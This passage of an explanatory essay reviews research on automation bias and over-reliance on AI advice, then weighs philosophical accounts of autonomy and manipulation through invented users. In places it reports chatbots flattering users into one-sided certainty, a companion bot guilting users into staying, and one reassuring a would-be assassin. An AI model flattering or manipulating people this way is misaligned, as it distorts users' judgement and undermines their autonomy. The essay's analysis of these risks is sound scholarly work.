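Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots existed. Automation bias can cause commission errors, in which someone acts on false advice despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Anna makes a commission error if she uses the chatbot's figure even though the payslip in front of her contradicts it, and an omission error if she overlooks a second income because the chatbot never asked about it.

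In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors with a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

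Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although they could have spotted the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map. They expected the aid to miss some events. On average, they thought it announced about 81 per cent of them, when it actually announced 94 per cent.

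Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives several possible explanations: people like to save effort, they try less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and they tend to obey whatever looks like an authority. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The students were also busy with the joystick, so every check took attention away from that task.

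Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so they evidently knew the right procedure but didn't follow it.

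According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the students without the aid outperformed those with it. They did so on the events where the aid failed, but in Skitka's NASA report the students with the aid did better overall.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
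| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" follows from the other figures. By the same arithmetic, the aid would have done more harm than good if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This assumes the students would have kept trusting it as before, but people who see a machine fail that often may start to check it.

### Why accuracy can't measure over-reliance

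The aid improved the students' overall score, but they still over-relied on it. An accuracy score combines the quality of the advice with how people use it. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Ben accepts every answer and gets 90 right. Carla corrects five of the ten mistakes but replaces five correct answers with wrong ones, so she also gets 90 right, even though she accepted only five wrong answers to Ben's ten.

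To see the difference, researchers have to record whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it. The table shows both for an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), but only for the problems on which people chose to consult an AI assistant.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 92.7% | 7.3% (under-reliance) |
| Advice was wrong | 79.8% (over-reliance) | 20.2% |

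People were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Their acceptance rates for the two were only 13 percentage points apart, compared with 100 points if they could always tell the difference.

Even this table can't show how much damage the wrong advice did, because some people who accepted it might have made the same mistake alone. To measure the damage, researchers also need to know how people answer without the machine.

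### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a defined task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning. For example, Anna is offloading if she works out her own tax and uses a calculator for the sums, but surrendering if she copies a chatbot's total without checking how it was calculated.

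In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others.

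People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

The faulty assistant made the same mistake that people tend to make on their own. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong, so many of those who accepted the bad advice would probably have been wrong without it. The bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, much less than one might expect from the 80 per cent acceptance rate.

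The experiment also doesn't show that such assistants make people less accurate overall, because the researchers decided how often this one would fail. If p is the share of problems on which the assistant is right, then

change in accuracy = 25.2 × p − 14.3 × (1 − p).

The first number is the gain in percentage points from right advice, and the second is the loss from wrong advice. The gain and loss balance when the assistant is right on about 36 per cent of problems. Even an assistant that was wrong half the time raised accuracy by about 5 points. One that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise it by about 23 points, if people used it in the same way. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but one wrong dose of medicine can matter more than many right answers.

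In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, this time pressure lowered accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the assistant was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. People who consulted the assistant followed its right advice 67 per cent of the time under time pressure and 80 per cent of the time without time pressure. They followed its wrong advice 72 and 75 per cent of the time, respectively. Time pressure didn't reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong, however.

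People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so in the first experiment, but not in the second.

"Surrender" may be too strong for some of this behaviour. The assistant gave a short explanation with each answer, and someone who read it carefully and found it convincing counts as following the advice, just like someone who copied the number at once. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be rational. Whether it can also be autonomous is a separate question.

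### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response is to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In some conditions they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often they declined.

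| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: saved AI answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With money at stake, the expected gain from answering is

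10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

where p is the chance of being right. Answering therefore pays only if p is above one half. In the second experiment, people playing for money got 33 per cent of the questions right without AI and 17 per cent with it. This works out at an average loss of about 1 cent per question without AI and about 6 cents with it.

People with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 38 for those without. Given that confidence, they had little reason to decline to answer. Their mistake was trusting the AI's answer so much.

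Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no obvious way of knowing this. Many people have seen a chatbot answer film questions correctly, and could reasonably expect it to know about a turtle. When no money was at stake, a wrong guess also carried no penalty. The fall in accuracy is harder to defend. Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2 per cent of answers right, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it, so some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

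Because the researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong, the experiments don't measure the net harm of using AI. When they tested the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. With a model that is usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers could mean people know more. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether good advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much as wrong advice does.

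### Experts and an ordinary, imperfect tool

Studies that test people with an AI's own mistakes show a more realistic balance of help and harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimates. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

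The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test requires. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (7 per cent) went from right to wrong when the AI was wrong, and 29 went from wrong to right. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But on average, the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage. Which measure matters more depends on whether a laboratory needs the exact percentage or just a decision about the test.

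The 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. But experts may judge a difficult image differently two weeks later even without advice. No group judged the images twice without advice, so it is unclear how many of the 38 changes the AI caused.

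An expert can also make this error without trusting the AI blindly. Suppose the true percentage is 20, an expert estimates 20 and the AI says 40. If the expert weights both estimates equally (w = 0.5 in the feedback loop), the final estimate is 30, which is on the wrong side of the line. Averaging works well when two independent estimates are equally reliable, but it will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own.

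Time pressure made the errors from right-to-wrong changes larger, but not more frequent. Experts relied on the AI less if they had more years of practice or had been more confident when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of earlier medical studies in which advice turned right decisions into wrong ones in 6 to 11 per cent of cases, so their 7 per cent is not unusual.

### What reduces over-reliance

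Money and feedback can help people use advice more selectively. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of all advice.

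But these incentives also helped people on the one problem that everyone had to solve without the assistant. Accuracy on that problem rose from 42 to 64 per cent, while accuracy with wrong advice rose from 31 to 46 per cent. People thought harder, but wrong advice remained about as harmful as before, because it lowered accuracy by about 19 points with incentives and 12 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement, because the same people got both.

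In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, money alone made people consult the AI less often and get more answers right when they had access to it, but only slightly increased their willingness to say "I don't know". Immediate feedback is also rare outside the laboratory. Anna may not learn about a mistake in her tax return for a year, and nobody will ever tell her whether the chatbot judged her sister fairly.

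Warnings are easier for a company to provide. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed existing experiments and found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and so did giving sources, which make an answer easier to check. Explanations sometimes made people rely more on all answers, including wrong ones.

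These findings fit earlier experiments by Vicente and Matute, in which telling people a biased AI's specific error rate protected them better than telling them the equivalent success rate. But Blanchard and colleagues note that most studies record only whether people followed the advice. Someone may doubt an answer and still use it because checking takes too long, which a warning can't fix.

Designers can also add features that make people stop and think before they accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. For example, a program might prompt users to explain why its suggestion could be wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which these features reduced over-reliance, although people found the most effective ones frustrating.

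Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors, such as a missing step. The "assumptions" prompt asked people to identify the assumptions behind one step of the AI's plan. The "what if" prompt asked them to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. One group got both prompts, and another got none.

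People who got the "assumptions" prompt accepted faulty work less often than those who got the "what if" prompt, but neither prompt, nor the two together, differed reliably from having no prompt. According to the paper's abstract, the "assumptions" prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. The difference between the prompts could also be because the "what if" prompt made people's judgement worse.

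In a further analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people with the "assumptions" prompt instead judged the AI's work less accurately than people with no prompt. A coding mistake might explain this contradiction, because the analysis also makes the tasks with errors look easier, although the raw results show they were harder. With or without such a mistake, the experiment is weak evidence that the prompt helps.

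People rated the "what if" prompt as more helpful, although it was associated with the most over-reliance. A company that chose between the prompts by asking its users would probably pick the worse one. Participants saw the AI's plan and draft before they answered any prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether people do better if they form their own view first. Anna could try this by writing down why she thinks her sister cancelled before she asks the chatbot.

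### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, watch for faults, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much.

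The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent errors. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible, even underestimated it, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and doing too little about how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. For example, a hospital could train its staff to recognise automation bias but give them too little time to check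 the results.

### Losing a skill

Relying on a machine could make people lose a skill they already have or keep them from learning one. They may also no longer need the skill. To show a loss, researchers have to test the same people, or at least similar ones, without the machine's help, both before and after they start using it.

Shaw and Nave cite a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies as evidence that this happens. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen with those from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The 95 per cent confidence interval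 for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A drop of this size could matter to patients. But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. Doctors might also choose to use AI for certain patients, which would change the mix of patients left in the group without it.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may still know how to recognise an adenoma but search the screen less carefully when the AI is off, because they are used to seeing a box appear around each growth. This would resemble an omission error more than a loss of knowledge, and it might disappear after a few weeks of practice. Researchers could test this by keeping the AI off for longer and seeing whether the detection rate recovers.

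### Never learning it

Students face a different risk because they use AI before they have learned the skill. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to manipulate a picture on the screen.

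In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school, with no detectable change among the youngest pupils, in fifth grade. When college students took supervised tests, their speed on the two kinds of problem did not diverge, so they had not simply become faster at word problems.

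The researchers then looked at whether college students still got the answers right under supervision. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2 to 44 per cent. If 60 per cent of students would otherwise have solved a problem, that fall in odds would leave about 53 per cent solving it. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

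Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use is likely to produce both a fall in supervised scores and a rise in unsupervised ones. The rise is good evidence that students use AI in unsupervised tests, but it doesn't show that using AI for practice caused the fall in supervised scores. Something else, such as weaker reading, could have made students worse at word problems and lowered their supervised scores, while they still used AI to raise their unsupervised ones. The data also don't record who used AI, and the times and the test results come from different groups of students.

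Experiments give stronger evidence about the cause. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers, and did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the tool does the work that students learn from.

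Rismanchian and colleagues also cite three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but made them give up sooner and do worse once they had to work without it.

A widely reported study of essay writing is much weaker evidence of lost learning. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Activity in different parts of the brain was less closely connected in those who used ChatGPT. The study had only 54 participants in three groups, though Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, call it "large-scale". Only 18 returned for a final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT.

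Weaker connections during the task suggest that people were doing less of the mental work, as we would expect when a machine writes part of the essay. Someone adding numbers with a calculator would probably also show less brain activity than someone adding them by hand. The weaker connections don't show that using the machine harmed people's brains or will make them write worse next month. The final session could test for a lasting effect, but it had too few people to do so reliably.

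### No longer needing it

Losing a skill does little harm if a machine can always do the work instead. Few people can calculate a square root by hand, and hardly anyone needs to. Anna may be right to forget the tax rules if the software is reliable and a mistake is easy to correct. A doctor whose AI system could fail in the middle of an examination has more reason to keep up their own skills.

People may also need to be skilled at a task to notice when the machine is wrong. Experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who were better at reasoning accepted less of its bad advice. Neither the pathology study nor Shaw and Nave's experiments changed anyone's skill, though, so the more skilled people may have been more careful for other reasons. If using AI weakens a skill, people may accept more of the machine's mistakes, rely on it more and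 practise even less. Each step is plausible, but no study has followed the same people through all of them.

Aviation Today suggested in 2000 that pilots who regularly switch off the computer and fly by hand are probably also better at monitoring it the rest of the time, but it gave no data. A hospital could test the idea by having some doctors work without AI one day a week and comparing how many of the AI's mistakes they and their colleagues catch on the other days.

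## When does influence by a machine reduce a person's autonomy?

Someone who forgets how to calculate their tax has lost a skill, but may still run their life by their own beliefs, values and choices. It is hard to say which influences prevent people from doing this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction do, but they disagree about why. A person can also be autonomous about some things and not others. For example, Anna may make her own career decisions even if a chatbot's influence determines how she sees her sister.

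Three invented users help compare the main accounts of autonomy. Anna spends three evenings with a chatbot that agrees with her about her sister's cancelled visits. She thinks it is neutral, becomes certain that her sister never cared and breaks off contact. Daniel hates writing, so he lets a chatbot write all his personal messages, from birthday greetings to condolences. He has thought about this and likes the results. Mira used to love jazz, but after ten years of a streaming service's recommendations she listens almost only to quiet piano music. She enjoys it and has never noticed the change.

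### Endorsing one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Anna may want to send her sister an angry message and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

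Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his craving and fights it in vain, so he acts on a desire he has disowned. Another never considers whether he wants to have the craving. The third is delighted to be an addict and would restore the craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself.

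Frankfurt was writing about free will, but many philosophers have developed his idea into an account of autonomy, on which people are autonomous when they endorse the desires they act on. The standard objection is that someone could plant both the desire and the endorsement. Watson raises the case of the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to love the lives it assigns them. These citizens may fully endorse their desires, and the account would then count them as autonomous. Frankfurt partly accepts this result. In a footnote, he imagines that someone deliberately addicted the willing addict, and says that both people may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug.

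It is also unclear why a second-order desire should have special authority. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a wholehearted commitment ends the series. Watson asks what people value, meaning what they judge to be good, rather than what they want to want. But he concedes that his account handles indoctrination no better, since a state can instill values as well as desires.

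### Accepting how a desire arose

The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrated the problem with two imaginary women who have the same values. Ann developed hers over many years, while brainwashers gave Beth hers overnight. If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, the difference must lie in their histories.

*The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) therefore adds a condition to endorsement. People must identify with what motivates them, and the process by which they come to identify with it must meet certain standards. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) quotes a version in which no influence may make that process "in some way alien to the individual". Beth doesn't count as autonomous under this condition, but it doesn't explain what makes an influence alien, as an account of autonomy should. Vice argues that a person can meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

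Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, gives a more exact test. He imagines a woman whose culture has taught her that wives must serve their husbands, however unhappy or abused they are. She moves to a place where she could leave, and her husband tells her she may, but she doesn't want to. Christman thinks she is unfree because of how she acquired this desire. On his account, a person is autonomous in relation to a desire if four conditions hold:

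1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
3. Nothing that impairs reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, explains why she didn't resist, unless she had autonomously chosen to expose herself to it.
4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which requires consistency but not true beliefs.

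The fourth condition can't protect Anna, because she could reason perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, as the users do in the model by Chandra and colleagues. The second condition is more useful, because Anna would probably have resisted the chatbot's influence if she had known that it would support whichever sister was typing.

But a thorough enough manipulation could also make someone approve of having been manipulated. The woman in Christman's example might look back on her upbringing and approve of it. To explain why her approval doesn't count, Christman has to say that the upbringing damaged her ability to reflect, and it is hard to distinguish an upbringing that did this from one that simply gave her values he rejects. He also assumes that people had childhoods free of manipulation, and admits that this is "highly artificial".

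In later work, Christman instead asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on its history under various conditions. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) objects that this test is too weak if only a severe inner break counts as alienation, and too demanding if any discomfort does. He proposes treating people as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

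### Options and social conditions

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. He held that an autonomous life requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food to live there for the rest of his life. He can decide when to eat and sleep, and may even come to like it, but he has no choices that could shape the course of his life.

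It is hard to say when a range of options is adequate. Counting them doesn't help, since a hundred brands of soap add little to anyone's autonomy. Raz held that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good, so losing bad options takes away nothing that matters. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds this too strong. Wall also disagrees in *Autonomy and options*, arguing that some people need access to morally bad options to have an adequate range. He adds that a setting that supports autonomy must preserve some existing options, which conflicts with welcoming new technology unreservedly.

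Relational accounts emphasise that people develop and exercise autonomy among other people. Mackenzie's *Relational autonomy* describes how social oppression can impair it. Some relational accounts treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, while others treat certain social conditions as part of autonomy itself.

Paul Benson's best-known example shows the appeal of such accounts. A nineteenth-century doctor tells his wife, in line with the medicine of his day, that her lively emotions are symptoms of a mental illness. She trusts him and stops trusting her own judgement. She may endorse her new view of herself and accept how she came to hold it, since it is reasonable to believe one's doctor. Benson concludes that autonomy also requires a sense of being competent to answer for one's own conduct. The husband is sincere, so people can lose autonomy even when nobody means to take it from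 them.

However, if a definition of autonomy includes social conditions and so implies that women in an oppressive society lack it, officials may feel entitled to overrule those women's choices. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that accounts of this kind end up recommending actions that reinforce oppression. Similarly, someone who decides that lonely users can't be choosing their AI companions autonomously has a reason to ignore what those users say.

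### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Dworkin and Raz both need to distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. Suppose three relatives want Anna to break with her sister. Her brother shows her messages in which their sister lied to her. This is persuasion, because he gives her a reason she can examine. Her father threatens to stop paying her rent if she stays in touch, which is coercion. She can still think clearly, but he has made staying in touch too expensive. Her aunt manipulates her by waiting until she is tired and hurt, then mentioning, as if by chance, every birthday her sister missed and leaving out the times her sister visited.

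Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers, software that nudges workers, and election campaigns that use psychological profiles. Secrecy is central to their definition because people can't guard against an influence they don't notice. But some manipulation seems to happen in the open. When a companion chatbot begs its user not to log off, the user may recognize the appeal to guilt and stay anyway.

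Flattery is often hidden in the relevant sense, since many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues mistook it for objectivity. It also works through a weakness, since people readily believe they are in the right. But "targeting" suggests an aim, and it isn't clear whose. Training on human feedback can produce flattery without any plan to mislead Anna, and OpenAI apparently didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people. If manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, neither the model nor the company manipulated those users. A company that discovered the flattery and kept it to increase usage would be harder to defend.

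Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, has proposed a weaker requirement. On his view, influence is manipulative when the influencer chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see the relevant reasons. This fits a developer who optimises for approval without checking which kinds of response get it. It fits the chatbot less well, because the chatbot may be unable to care about anything, and in that case it can't be careless either.

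Intent matters a great deal for blame, but less for autonomy. Anna would have heard the same one-sided replies and drawn the same conclusion whether or not anyone meant to influence her. Intent can still matter in practice, because someone who wants to control her will adapt when she resists.

Manipulation doesn't always reduce autonomy either. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Suppose the aunt plays on Anna's fears to get her to see a doctor about a lump. When Anna learns of the trick, she says she would have gone anyway. Her decision fits her own values, although her aunt still treated her badly. In *Constructing the inner citadel* (1988), Christman distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy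 as a right. On this distinction, the aunt can violate Anna's right to make up her own mind without damaging her ability to do so.

### Anna, Daniel and Mira

The table applies each account to the three users.

| What autonomy requires | Anna, after the flattery | Daniel, who delegates his messages | Mira, whose tastes drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing one's desires (Frankfurt) | Autonomous if she stands by her anger | Autonomous | Autonomous if she is happy to follow her tastes |
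| Endorsing them without alien influence (Dworkin) | Not autonomous if the flattery shaped what she endorses | Autonomous | Unclear |
| Accepting how they arose (Christman) | Not autonomous if she would have resisted the process | Autonomous | Depends on how she would react to her listening history |
| Abilities, options and independence (Raz) | Not autonomous if the flattery was manipulation | Autonomous while he can still write for himself | Depends on which other music she still comes across |
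| Suitable social conditions (relational accounts) | Doubtful if nobody else can now contradict her | Doubtful if he no longer trusts his own words | Probably autonomous |

Frankfurt's account disagrees with the others about Anna because she fully endorses what she feels. The historical accounts are more convincing about her case, and they suggest an experiment. After people have discussed a quarrel with a chatbot, researchers could show some of them how it answers when the other side tells the story. If Anna is then no longer certain, her certainty depended on something that had been hidden from her. If she remains certain, the result is harder to interpret. She may have had good reasons of her own, but experiments since the 1970s have shown that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented.

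Daniel passes nearly every test because he knows what he is doing and can stop. Friends who treasure his condolences might feel deceived, but that would wrong them, not reduce his autonomy. His claim to autonomy is weaker if he sends messages unread, because he has chosen to delegate without choosing what each message commits him to. He may, for example, promise to visit a cousin without knowing it. Feminist philosophers have long debated similar cases of excessive deference to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists these among the hard cases, along with preferences that people unconsciously adapt to oppressive conditions. Whether Daniel's case belongs there depends on whether he delegates because he dislikes the chore or because he believes that anything he wrote himself would be worthless.

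Mira's case is the hardest to judge, since nobody deceived her and no single recommendation mattered much. To apply Christman's account, we would have to show her ten years of listening history. She might laugh, or she might feel that she had lost something without agreeing to it. *Autonomy and History* (2014) discusses a different test, proposed by Mikhail Valdman, in which the origin of a desire is irrelevant. A desire becomes a person's own when she deliberately decides that it is worth keeping. Mira has made no such decision. But she never decided to like jazz either, and may like it because her father was always playing it. Valdman's test would therefore disqualify most people's tastes.

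Quante's default seems more reasonable for Mira. Her tastes count as her own unless someone gives a specific reason for doubt. One such reason would be evidence that the service recommended quiet piano because it was cheap to license, and made everything else hard to find. Raz's account would then also count against the service, because Mira could technically play almost any recording but would benefit little from options she never came across.

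### Knowing oneself through a chatbot

Most of these tests rely on people's ability to examine themselves. Anna has to ask whether she stands by her anger and whether she accepts how it arose. If she puts those questions to the same chatbot, her answers are no longer independent of the influence she is trying to assess.

Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, examines how technology enters this process. Some devices supply facts, such as how far someone walked or how well they slept. They also influence which facts seem important, and a step count can come to stand for health because steps are easy to count. Other services offer interpretations, such as the "listening personality" Spotify has given its listeners, with labels like The Early Adopter and The Time Traveller. If Mira received a label that suited her new habits, she might start to see the drift as part of her character.

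Chatbots go further because they respond. Osler imagines telling one about a difficult conversation at work and hearing that she had been brave. She might never have described herself that way, and the word changes how she sees what she did. Friends do this too, and according to Osler, people form the stories they tell about themselves largely in conversation, as others ask questions, show surprise or disagree. Osler's sister, for example, would agree that she is bossy but look doubtful if she called herself quiet.

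A user may give a chatbot too much authority over such a story. Osler takes the term "narrative deference" from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne, who uses it for letting someone else decide what a central experience in one's life meant. People may defer to a chatbot because it feels like a conversation partner and, being a machine, seems impartial. But it has learned common prejudices from its training text, including ideas about which lives are normal.

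Osler also worries that users have too much control. They can get a sycophantic chatbot to confirm almost any story by choosing what to mention and how to ask. She gives the extreme example of Jaswant Singh Chail, arrested in 2021 over an attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his companion chatbot, Sarai, reassured him of his abilities. He was later diagnosed with psychosis, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary users.

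Flattery can combine these two worries, even though they sound like opposites. Anna steers the chatbot towards her own version of events without noticing, then takes its agreement for an independent opinion, so she influences the answer too much and also trusts it too much.

Talking to a machine can also improve self-knowledge. Many people find it easier to discuss something shameful when nobody is there to judge them. Osler cites Anna Bortolan's argument that digital records can help people with depression. Someone having a bad week might see from a mood diary that earlier bad weeks ended, which is hard to remember at the time. The diary helps because it preserves evidence from outside the person's current mood, which a chatbot that only reflects that mood can't provide.

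### People have always influenced one another

A common reply to worries about machine influence is that nobody invents their own values. Parents, teachers and friends shape people long before they can reflect, and advertisers and preachers continue to influence them later. If such influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* accepts that people are not the ultimate source of their values, and holds that autonomy requires only the capacity to assess those values critically.

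The reply succeeds against anyone who objects to influence simply because it comes from a machine. Human influence isn't always better. Osler notes that families can keep reminding someone of childhood mistakes, and that a malicious partner can discourage every sign of independence. A fair chatbot might be the first to tell such a person that they are capable.

But the reply doesn't help Anna, because on the historical accounts, influence reduces a person's autonomy only when she would reject it if she understood it. Anna knows that her mother has always preferred her sister, and she can allow for that. She also knows several people who disagree with her mother. She doesn't know the chatbot's leanings this well, and if she stops asking anyone else, she won't hear other opinions that might reveal them.

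### Deferring to a better adviser

People often govern their lives well by letting someone else decide. A passenger defers to the pilot, and a patient who picks a good surgeon has made an autonomous choice even if she can't follow the operation. Raz defended a similar view, roughly that one person has authority over another when the second acts on the right reasons more successfully by following the first's instructions than by deciding alone. By this standard, Anna would be wise to follow excellent tax software.

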